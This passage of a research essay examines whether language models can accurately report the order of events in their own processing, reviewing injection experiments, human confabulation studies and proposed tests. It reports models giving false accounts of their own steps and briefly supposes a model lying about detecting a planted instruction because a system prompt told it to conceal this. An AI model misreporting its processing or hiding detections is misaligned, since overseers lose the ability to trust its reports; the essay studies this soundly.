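2. At the end of the prompt, a group of attention heads in the middle layers responds to the changed keys and values. These "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position at all.
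3. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" attend to the token *after* position 6 and bring back information about the location.
4. The model gives the label for position 6.

Interventions support both roles. Copying the outputs of 32 gate heads from an injected run into a clean one made the model report a position more often, and copying clean outputs into an injected run made it answer "none" more often. Redirecting the router heads to another candidate usually changed the reported position, though less reliably in Gemma. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 percent.

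For the concepts that models located better, the largest component of the change in the keys was 1.1 to 1.2 times as big as for the others, but the gate heads' queries picked it up 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. The size of the disturbance was therefore not the main reason models located these concepts better. A model may report one event and miss another because its attention heads pick up the first more strongly, even if both left similar traces.

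Hahami and colleagues found even higher accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose yes-or-no answers had been uninformative. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. A general shift towards "yes" can't help the model choose the right sentence. The model chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time when the injection was at layer 2, but its accuracy was around chance or below it from layer 11 upwards.

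They found that the network needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a simpler version with five sentences, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the correct sentence, but the answer became readable only gradually between layers 4 and 20. An injection at layer 20 of 32 leaves too few layers for this, and the network also weakens the disturbance from layer to layer. The same problem would apply to the imaginary misspelling detected at layer 30 of 34.

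The best scores came from injections at layer 2, where the network has done little beyond reading the tokens. These scores may therefore reflect something more like corrupting the input than planting a thought. Hahami and colleagues didn't run the control in which the concept's name appears in the text.

### From one location to an order

A model that can locate one event may not be able to put two in order. Zou and colleagues used one injection per trial, always at the same layer for a given model, so their experiment did not test ordering.

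To report that "bread" came before "trumpets", a model would have to detect both concepts, link each to its position, and compare the positions. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that the second step could fail even if the first succeeded. The model might detect disturbances at positions 3 and 7 but be unable to tell which was "bread".

The router heads could also have trouble with two events. An attention head's weights across all positions must add up to one, so the two positions would compete. If the stronger injection raised its position's score by 2 and the weaker by 1, from equal starting points, the stronger would get $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73 percent, of the attention they share. The head's output would then mostly reflect the stronger event, and a model asked which came first might name that one.

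Hahami and colleagues tested two injections at once, but asked which was stronger rather than which came first. They injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, then swapped the strengths without changing the text. With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, Llama answered correctly 83 percent of the time. So a model can compare two of its own earlier states when the text gives no clue, but this test compared their strength, which is the property most likely to be confused with order.

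The location results are more promising for cases like "Jon" and "John", where the model can detect the mismatch only at the second name, at token 900. The router heads retrieve information from the place where an internal event left its trace. If detecting the mismatch leaves a similar trace near token 900, such a head could retrieve it from there instead of from "Jon". This is a guess, because injected concepts are much stronger and stranger than anything a typo is likely to produce.

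### Recalling an earlier intention

Some order reports are about a model's own words. "I meant to say that" implies that an intention came before the word. Lindsey tested claims like this using the fact that developers can write part of a model's reply themselves. (They call this prefilling, which has nothing to do with the prefill phase.)

Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually said that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation while injecting the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and in some cases made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

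Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" *after* the forced answer, while the model read the question about whether it had meant that answer. The text was identical each time, so a model judging only from the text would have had no reason to change its answer. This is good evidence that when Claude says whether it chose a word, it relies partly on stored results from before that word.

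It also comes closest to a report that depends on which of two events came first. But the network may not need to represent their order. Lindsey suggests that an attention head compares the word in the reply with what the model had been about to say. If the comparison happens at the word itself, the causal mask keeps out any concept injected afterwards, even if nothing in the network encodes "before" or "after". This mechanism could support the report "I intended it before I said it", but it wouldn't help the model report the order of two oddities in a prompt.

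Success at one kind of self-report may not carry over to another. The injection most affected claims of intention when it was applied slightly over halfway up the network. It was ineffective for this purpose about two thirds of the way up, at the layer that worked best for detecting and naming injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms, so a model that does well on either could still be poor at judging order.

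When Claude accepted "bread" as its own word, its answer was wrong even though it depended on a real earlier state. The concept had been active before the word appeared but had not produced it. The same mistake might happen without injection. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its line about the starving rabbit, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. If someone had forced the line to end in "habit", Claude might have found that word among its earlier activations and said it had planned to use it, although "habit" had been only one of the options.

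## When an account of the sequence is made up

People also make up reasons, as Claude did when it explained why bread had come to mind. In psychology experiments, people have given detailed reasons for choices they never made. These experiments help explain how a model could give a convincing account of the order of its processing without any record of that order.

Confabulation sounds sincere but isn't based on access to one's own processing, and it can be hard to tell from a correct inference. In the message with the planted instruction, the instruction comes at token 800 and "Jon" becomes "John" at token 900. If the network detects the instruction at token 800, the report "I noticed the instruction first" is true. A model could infer this from the word positions and its knowledge of transformers. Its report would then be true but not introspective, since anyone with the message and the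 same knowledge could reach the same answer. A confabulating model might write the same sentence out of habit and be right by luck.

Suppose the model reports that it noticed the misspelling first. This could be an honest error, if the model retrieved a real trace of the mismatch but linked it to "Jon" instead of "John". It could also be a lie, if the network represented the correct order and the model stated the opposite, perhaps because a system prompt told it to hide that it had detected the instruction. If the report is confabulated, the model either lacks the correct order or doesn't use it. We can't tell which of these happened from the report alone.

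### Reasons that outsiders can guess

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their own judgments mostly by considering how plausible it is that a given cause would have had that effect, rather than by consulting a memory of how they reached them. This feels to them like introspection.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the idea by asking women to read a long application file for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. Readers rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate each factor's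 real influence by comparing average ratings with and without it.

A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked the person. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports with real effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | −.31 | .89 |
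| Sympathetic | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligent | .94 | .99 |
| Flexible | .11 | .77 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed just as well, and their guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. For the other ratings, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs, which happen to be accurate for intelligence. They proposed counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. By this standard, a correct report about the pasted message doesn't count as awareness if a stranger who read the message would have guessed the same order.

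Another of their experiments comes closer to a report of temporal order. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly, and those who saw the cold version rated the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent as more irritating. These features were essentially the same in both versions, so the coldness must have made them seem more irritating. But the students said that disliking these features had lowered their opinion of the teacher. They had reversed cause and effect, and presumably also the order in which the two reactions formed.

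These results don't prove that people have no access to their thinking. The correlations in the table compare averages across people for only five factors, so they could hide individual readers who knew what had influenced them. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and they found clear evidence of access when they reanalyzed the job-application data. They also objected that the theory, as stated, couldn't be falsified. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate.

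In the best-known of these studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more recent criticism that matters more for reports of order. It argues that the study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from introspecting on the process of deciding. That seems right, since a shopper could be wrong about why they preferred the last pair but correctly remember examining it last.

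Nisbett and Wilson partly allow for this, because they accept that people know what they attended to and the intermediate results of their thinking. They discuss a psychology professor who solved a puzzle by swinging a cord like a pendulum and reported that an image of monkeys swinging from trees appeared at the same time as the solution. They don't doubt that the image occurred, and they suggest that it may have come before the last steps of the solution and even helped with them. On their account, people could correctly report the order in which such things came to mind and still be wrong about what produced them.

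### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In most of these studies, researchers could detect false explanations only by comparing groups. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect them in individuals. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

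People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including those who mentioned it later, the figure was at most 26 percent. Even this is too high, because people who catch one switch start looking for others. With the trials after each person's first detection removed, the rates fall to 8.2 and 20.4 percent, according to Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*

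Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found the reasons for switched and real choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some participants cited a feature that only the switched face had, which couldn't have been why they chose the original. Others described the original face, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. The original choice therefore still influenced at least some of the answers.

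People's reasons for their real choices resembled their reasons for choices they hadn't made, which shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an account is true. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which even the reasons for real choices are usually confabulated. The similarity doesn't establish this, since a true account and an invented one can sound alike. People might also have come to prefer the photograph once they believed they had chosen it. They would then be describing a real preference but be wrong about when they formed it.

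Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for one of the three switched choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall the moment of choosing, including what they had seen, heard and felt. Participants then detected the switch 80 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that people can access their decisions with the right help. However, the photograph lay face down during the interview, so participants described the original face before they saw the substitute. The interview may have mainly strengthened their memory of the face. Either way, participants in the original experiment who missed the switch hadn't necessarily lost all the relevant information.

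Lindsey's experiment with forced words was a similar test for Claude, which, unlike most of these participants, usually disowned the substitute.

### Accounts of a sum and a poem

The clearest example of a model giving a false account of its own steps involves simple addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum, and another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The network combines the two results to get 95.

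When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, saying that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. With that method, one can't finish the tens column without the carry from the ones column. But the network's two routes ran in parallel, so it did not add the ones first and then the tens. Claude could truthfully have said that it worked out partial results before it combined them.

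Claude probably gave this account because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training on text rewarded it for predicting the right sum by whatever method worked, and also for predicting how people explain sums. Nothing required the explanation to match the method. If Claude had written out each column before giving its answer, the same explanation would have accurately described the written steps, though not necessarily what happened inside the network at each token.

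Gemini's account of its elephant poem is harder to check because nobody traced the network as it wrote. But some of the sequence conflicts with the order of the poem's lines. Gemini said that in the second of its six steps it pictured elephants on the savanna, which led to the second and fifth lines, and that in the third it thought of their trumpeting, which led to the fourth line. A model that writes from left to right must write the fourth line before the fifth. The account could still be true if Gemini had planned the image in the fifth line early, as Claude sometimes plans a rhyme, but nothing in the exchange suggests that it did.

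The claim about the last step, revision, is more clearly false. Gemini said that it made small changes to the wording until the poem felt right. Comșa and Shanahan note that this might make sense for a model that reasons before it answers, but the version they used didn't do that, so it had no draft to revise. They are more sympathetic to the claim that it chose a rhyme scheme, because the rhyme in the first two lines influenced the later ones. But Gemini listed this choice fifth, after the images and themes of the whole poem, even though it had established the pattern by the end of the second line.

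In their other example, Gemini inferred its temperature setting from the style of its replies. It was right when the setting was low but not when they raised it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites a later finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

### Where an invented order could come from

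Reports of processing order are especially easy to make up because human writing contains a pattern to copy. Reviewers and proofreaders often write "the first thing I noticed" or "on a second look", and usually follow the first phrase with something obvious and the second with something subtle. A model that has learned this pattern can write such a report using only two items and some way to rank them, both of which the prompt provides.

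The prompt in the original example provides at least three ways to rank the misspelled name at token 100 and the planted instruction at token 800.

| Cue | Which item the model would report first | A change that should reverse the report |
|---|---|---|
| Text order | The name | Move the instruction above the name |
| Salience, or how much an item stands out | The instruction | Put the name in large capitals and the instruction in a dull legal footer |
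| Importance, or how much an item matters | The instruction | Make the instruction harmless and the name that of the payee on a bank transfer |

The model's sentence, "I noticed the suspicious instruction first and the misspelled name second", lists the two in the order we would expect from their salience or importance, which is the reverse of their order in the text. Salience and importance agree here, but they can differ. One wrong letter in a payee's name is easy to miss but could send money to the wrong person, while a row of asterisks stands out but usually doesn't matter.

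The user's request could also determine which cue the model relies on. "Walk me through the message" suggests an account in text order, while "Was anything worrying?" suggests starting with the greatest danger. A model that relied only on these cues might report opposite orders for the two requests, even if it had processed the message identically before reading either request.

A report based on cues in the text can still be true, because those cues can also affect the processing. An alarming instruction may become reportable at a lower layer than a letter missing from a name, and moving the instruction above the name can change which detection depends on the other. But if the cues alone would have produced the same report, the report gives us no reason to think the model had access to the order of its processing.

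The model's confidence is also little reason to believe its account. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people feel most certain about a cause when there are few candidates and one of them is salient and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. Similarly, when a message contains two oddities and one is a security threat, it is easy to make up a simple story about which the model processed first.

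### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Some experiments suggest that models' descriptions of themselves contain more than plausible guesses. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies to a prompt, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own behavior better than a different model trained on the same facts about that behavior.

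A model could predict a feature of its own reply by working out the reply internally and then extracting that feature, without knowing how it produced the reply. If it predicts that it would *mention* the instruction before the misspelling, it might even wrongly conclude that it *noticed* the instruction first.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. A model may predict itself better than it predicts others simply because no other model is as similar to it. To test this, they asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. If model $A$ has special access to itself, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-twin $B$:

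$$r(\text{stated}_A, \text{probability}_A) > r(\text{stated}_A, \text{probability}_B),$$

where $r$ is the correlation across sentence pairs. Some of the twins were copies of the same model that had started training from different random values.

A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but comparing a model with itself gave no extra advantage beyond that similarity. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded .25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. These findings weaken the case for self-knowledge in models that haven't been trained to predict themselves, but they don't refute the result of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to do so.

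The same objection applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations help predict its behavior better than explanations from other models that gave the same answer. The comparison used only models from other families, so similarity could account for some or all of the advantage.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a design that rules out guessing from common sense. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary agents, such as a Macbeth who shops for condos. Each agent gave random weights between −100 and 100 to five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature and compared the answers with the weights inferred from the models' own choices.

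| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the agents' preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| After learning the preferences | .54 | .50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

In the last round of training, the researchers tested the models on agents whose weights the models had not been shown. This round also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The correlation between those reports and the weights the trained models actually used rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in the smaller model.

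This is good evidence that a model can report facts about its decisions that it couldn't infer from common sense or the text in front of it. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, since learning a preference might also have taught them to describe it. A preference is also easier to report than an order of events because it stays the same across conversations, so a model can learn it once. The order in which a network detects two oddities can change with every message.

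### Training models to report their own order

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to studying reports of internal events. They used interpretability methods to produce correct answers about a model's computations, then trained models to give those answers. In one task, they inserted a feature vector from Llama-3.1-8B into the model's input, and the model had to describe the kind of text that activates the feature.

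After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on features it hadn't seen, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B. On whole activations, which are harder to describe, they scored 50 and 21 on a different measure. The older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B on both tests. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 13 on whole activations, but 34 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's vectors into its format. Much of Llama-3.1-8B's advantage may therefore come from receiving vectors in a compatible format, which a closely related model can also use. The models also received the vector as an input, so they didn't have to retrieve an earlier state of their own.

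Another of their tasks is more relevant to order. The model had to predict whether its output would change if researchers replaced the activations at a particular token position and block of layers. A model that could do this accurately would have some access to information about where in its processing something mattered. But the blocks are coarse, each covering a quarter of the network. In Gemma's 34 layers, the imaginary detections at layers 12 and 30 would fall in different blocks, but detections at layers 12 and 16 would fall in the same one.

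Training could probably improve some order reports. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen learned to report changes that it previously hadn't, so training can connect information already in the activations to a model's reports. The difficulty is finding correct answers to train on, which depends on what "first" means. Researchers know the order of two injected concepts because they chose the token positions. They could use the commitment time that Zhang and colleagues defined as the moment a model settles on an answer. For layers, they would have to choose whether "noticed" means that the information was decodable, in use or reportable, and then measure both onsets. Training would not help with clock time, because the activations don't depend on the schedule, apart from rounding.

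Measuring the onsets would require interventions as well as readouts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's activations and asked it to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behavior. The agent was no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually revealed both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but when the researchers checked one tool's descriptions, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Labels based on such readouts might teach a model which concepts were present but not which came first.

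Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem in their training data by running the experiments. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then trained models to predict the results of such edits to their own prompts, and the models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Training data for order reports could similarly come from experiments that locate each detection by changing activations and observing the effect.

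The examples would also need to include many messages in which the measured order differs from text order, salience and importance. Otherwise the model could score well by learning to use those cues better. Training could also change the order itself, since it alters the network. Li and colleagues avoid this by leaving the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it. If developers trained the model that users talk to, they would need to measure its onsets again afterwards.

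Even then, accurate reports might not come from access to the events. Nisbett and Wilson note that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers are somewhat better than most people at saying how they weigh evidence, and suggest that these professionals may just remember the rules from their training. Likewise, a model might learn that it usually detects planted instructions at lower layers than misspellings, and report that order whenever a message contains both. It would usually be right, but it would give the same report even when it had detected the misspelling first.

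## What a valid test of an order report would require

To detect whether a model is reporting a learned order regardless of its actual processing, researchers would need cases where the processing happens in the opposite order, and a way to confirm that it does.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have asked a language model which of two events in its own processing came first and then checked the answer. *Introspection via localization*, a 2025 post by Godet, asked models where in a text a thought had been injected. It altered one place per trial, as have most later studies. Hahami and colleagues altered two sentences in the same trial but asked which injection was stronger. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by three of the same researchers, reuses that strength comparison.

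### Conditions for a valid report

To be testable, an order report needs a definition of "first" and two identifiable events. The report "I noticed the suspicious instruction first and the misspelled name second" has neither. Suppose the message has "Jon" at token 100, the instruction at token 800 and "John" at token 900. "Noticing the misspelled name" could mean reading "Jon", which comes before the instruction, or detecting that the two spellings differ, which is possible only after it. A testable claim would be that the network detected the instruction before it detected the mismatch.

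The order of the events must also be the same under every schedule, meaning every order in which hardware could run the computations. Detections at token 100, layer 30 and at token 800, layer 12 fail this requirement because they could be computed in either order. A mismatch detected at token 900, layer 20 meets it, since the detection comes after the instruction on any hardware.

Researchers can also fix the order by making the model write something between the two events. Suppose the user sends the message in two parts and the model answers "Ready" after the first. That word depends on everything the network computed for the first part below its top layer, and every cell in the second part depends on that word. The network therefore can't start processing the second part until it has finished those computations for the first.

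A trace of both events has to survive until the model answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that this condition can be very easy to meet. They added a vector to one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout training, and trained a probe to identify the sentence. Before the model was trained, the probe was right 37 percent of the time (chance was 11 percent). After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly on 90 percent of trials.

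In networks with random weights, a probe could still find the sentence more often than chance 256 tokens later. A trace of location can therefore come from the architecture alone, so its presence is little evidence of what the model can report. A better test is to remove the trace. When Rubin and colleagues blocked all attention from later tokens to the altered sentence in the layers above the injection, the change vanished from the later activations. If the model's order report depends on such a trace, its accuracy should fall to chance when attention is blocked in the same way.

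The model's report must change when the order changes. Accuracy on average isn't enough, as the time estimates in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* illustrate. OLMo3-7B guessed 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but its guesses were almost uncorrelated with the real times across tasks (−0.06).

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found a less obvious failure, which they call causal bypass. They trained small models to report internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron at a given token. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the natural activations. But when the researchers replaced an activation in a higher layer with another value, the reports mostly didn't reflect the change unless the token was near the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals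 that usually accompany it.

An order report based on how alarming each item is could fail in the same way. Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training on replaced values, though the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training.

Finally, the text must not reveal the answer, as it does with "Jon" and "John". The same text has to occur with both orders, so researchers have to change the activations directly.

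### A proposed experiment with two injected concepts

In a proposed experiment, a researcher sends a model forty short messages, each a neutral sentence such as "The train arrives at noon", and the model answers "Ready" to each. The researcher injects the concept of bread while the model processes one sentence and the concept of trumpets while it processes another. Both injections are at the same layer, and each stops at the end of its sentence, so they can affect the final answer only through the cache, as in *Latent Introspection*.

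After the last message, the researcher asks which thought came first, with "bread" as option 1 and "trumpets" as option 2, and records the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. The researcher then repeats the conversation with the injected concepts swapped. The text is identical in both conversations, so if the swap consistently changes the answer, the answer depends on the injections. If the model writes anything except "Ready" in either conversation, the researcher discards the pair, because the reply might mention one of the concepts.

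At the same relative strength, the finished OLMo model located 90 percent of injections made at layer 0 but only 38 percent of those made at layer 6, so failure at one layer wouldn't show that a model lacks the ability. Researchers should use separate trials to find a layer and strength that work well, then keep both constant during the test.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) offers a way to limit the strength of the disturbance. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences, by adding noise to its activations or zeroing some of them at random, and asked eight models which sentence had been disturbed. They also asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. For every model, a range of strengths affected its answers about the disturbance but left at least 95 percent of its answers to the easy questions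 correct. The order experiment should stay within such a range.

Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an injection without identifying the concept. Researchers should therefore begin with single injections and keep only the concepts that the model can both name and locate. Alternatively, they could inject one concept twice at different strengths and ask whether the stronger injection came first, so that the model doesn't have to name anything.

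A model could also give the right answer after locating only one concept. If bread was in the third of forty messages, it probably came before trumpets, wherever trumpets was. Suppose there are $n$ messages, the concepts are $d$ messages apart, and every placement is equally common. If $d$ is at most half of $n$, a model that knows exactly where bread was, and nothing about trumpets, can be right at most

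$$\frac{n}{2(n-d)}$$

of the time. With ten messages and a gap of five, this is 100 percent, so a short conversation wouldn't test whether the model had compared two events. With forty messages and a gap of four, it is only 56 percent.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | Explanation it tests | What a valid report should do |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | The model prefers one concept or option anyway | Show no preference, or one that researchers can subtract |
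| Random vectors instead of both concepts | Any disturbance is enough to change the answer | Stay the same when the vectors swap places |
| Answer options in reverse order | The model picks option 1 or the concept listed first | Name the same concept under its new number |
| "Which came second?" | The model names whichever concept is more active | Name the other concept |
| An observer that reads only the text | The transcript contains a clue | Follow the swap, while the observer's answers don't |
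| A different schedule | The answer depends on how the server did the work | Stay the same, apart from rounding |

A model could easily appear to report which injection came first when it is only reporting which was stronger, so researchers should make the earlier injection the stronger one in half of the trials and the weaker one in the other half. They could also ask which of the two concepts is a food. The answer should be bread regardless of the order, just as the models in the noise experiment could usually tell which sentence was about animals regardless of which one the researchers had disturbed.

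An injected concept can also make a model more likely to say the concept's name, as *Introspection or entropy?* points out. That post tests for this by injecting one concept and asking about another. To check order reports the same way, researchers could inject bread and trumpets but ask whether volcanoes or violins came first. Swapping the order of the injections shouldn't affect the answer.

The random-vector control is harder to interpret, because experiments have given different results on whether models can locate random vectors. Unlike the models that Zou and colleagues tested, the OLMo model located them more often than chance. With injections at layer 6, it located random vectors 33 percent of the time and concept vectors 43 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. But even if a model can locate two random vectors, nothing about them should lead it to call either one "bread".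 The random vectors should disturb the model's output about as much as the concept vectors do, as Ferrara recommends, and not just have the same length.

Replacing only one concept with a random vector would also be informative. If the model still answers as well as before, it may be identifying one concept and giving the other concept's name to whatever else it detects.

Researchers could change the schedule by altering the chunk size or by running the whole finished conversation through a single prefill. Both would keep the same vectors in the same places, though rounding may change a few answers. When Rubin and colleagues reran their inputs, up to 5 percent of their probes' predictions changed, so researchers should compare any differences between schedules with the differences between two runs on the same schedule.

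In the single prefill, the "Ready" replies are already in the text, so the two injected cells no longer have a fixed order in time. The model should still give the same answer, which would show that its report follows the order of the messages in which the events occurred. That order matches the order in time only when the conversation happens live.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose the model says that bread came first on 70 percent of the trials where it did and on 40 percent of the trials where trumpets came first. Counting the former as hits and the latter as false alarms gives

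$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.70) - \Phi^{-1}(0.40) \approx 0.524 - (-0.253) \approx 0.78.$$

With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, the model is right 65 percent of the time. If there were 100 independent trials of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval for d′ would run from about 0.42 to 1.14. The real interval would be wider, because many trials would share sentences and concepts.

A model might always name the word that comes earlier in the text. If the question always lists bread before trumpets, this model answers "bread" on every trial. Its hit and false-alarm rates are both 100 percent, so its d′ is zero. (In practice, researchers replace rates of 100 percent with slightly lower ones, such as 99.5, because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite.) If bread really came first in 80 percent of trials, the model would be right 80 percent of the time, but its d′ would still be zero.

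How accuracy changes with the distance between the events provides further evidence. If the model compares two noisy position codes, the probability of a correct answer should rise with the gap $d$ roughly as $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the comparison. People produce the same kind of curve when they judge whether a click or a flash came first. The table assumes forty messages and a $\sigma$ of four messages.

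| Gap in messages | Guessing | Knowing one location, at best | Comparing two noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 84% |
| 8 | 50% | 63% | 98% |

Accuracy that stays at 50 percent at every gap suggests guessing. Accuracy that rises with the gap doesn't by itself show that the model is comparing locations, because a model that knows only one location also does better at wider gaps. Accuracy above the third column is evidence of a comparison, and it is easiest to see at moderate gaps. At a gap of twenty, knowing one location is enough to answer every question.

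A high d′ with these controls would show that the model's answer depends on the order of two earlier internal events, but it would not provide the evidence of a separate monitoring process that Singh and colleagues also ask for.

### A harder version with natural events

Success with injected concepts may not carry over to ordinary reading. Tang and colleagues require a model to do well on both natural and altered signals. A model that does well only on natural signals may be using causal bypass, and one that does well only on altered signals may just be detecting anomalies.

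For natural events, the order in which the model recognizes them should sometimes differ from their order in the text. If researchers only varied whether the second spelling, "John", came before or after the planted instruction, an observer could work out the answer from the text.

A better design, also a proposal, uses one message with "Jon" at token 100, "John" at tokens 400 and 900, and the instruction at token 800. The user sends it in three parts, split just before the instruction and just before the last "John", and the model writes "Ready" after each of the first two. Normally, the network can detect the mismatch between the spellings at token 400, before it reads the instruction. In the altered runs, researchers remove the sign of the mismatch from the activations between tokens 400 and 899, so the network can't detect it until token 900. The model should then report that it noticed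 the instruction first, although the text hasn't changed. A model that answers from the position of "Jon" would say the misspelling came first in every run and have a d′ of zero.

Researchers would have to remove the model's representation of the mismatch without removing the name. They could record activations after "John" in many messages where the earlier spelling is "Jon" and many where it is "John", and use the average difference between the two sets as the direction to remove. If removing it also erased the word at token 400, they would in effect have edited the message, and the model could infer the new order from what was left. They should check that the model can still correctly repeat the names at tokens 100 and 400, and that neither a probe nor a lens finds the mismatch before token 900.

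### Which onset counts as the right answer

The hardest problem is that the right answer depends on how researchers measure when an event began. Injecting concepts doesn't completely avoid this problem. The researcher knows when each vector entered the network, but the wording of the final question could determine the order in which the concepts become reportable. The experiment with bread and trumpets therefore has to define "first" as first to enter the network.

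With natural events, the measures can disagree about a single message. These token positions are invented.

| Measure | Mismatch | Instruction | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects it | 400 | 800 | the mismatch |
| A lens shows it in reportable form | 900 | 800 | the instruction |
| Removing it changes the summary | 1,020 | 810 | the instruction |

If the model reports that it noticed the instruction first, it is right by two measures and wrong by the third. Researchers should calculate d′ separately for each measure instead of treating one as the correct order. Messages on which all the measures agree give the clearest test of whether the model has any access to the order. Messages on which they disagree can show which meaning of "first" the model's reports follow. If its reports matched the lens in 80 of 100 disagreements between the lens and the probe, "first" in those reports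 would probably mean something closer to "first reportable" than to "first detectable".

Researchers still need to choose a main measure before they see the results. A model with no access to the order of its processing would have a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests, if each had a 5 percent false-positive rate. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different cutoffs and lenses, and separately report any messages for which the measured order changes.

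Another measure needs no access to the activations. Researchers could stop the message after each sentence, ask in a separate run whether anything looks odd, and record when the model first mentions each problem. The question may itself make a problem reportable, so this measures what the model could have said if asked, not what it had already put into words. But instead of asking "What did you notice first?", researchers could ask more precisely which problem the model would have mentioned first if interrupted, and compare its answer with the results of the interrupted runs. The model might still answer by predicting its own behavior from the text, so the altered runs would be necessary here too.
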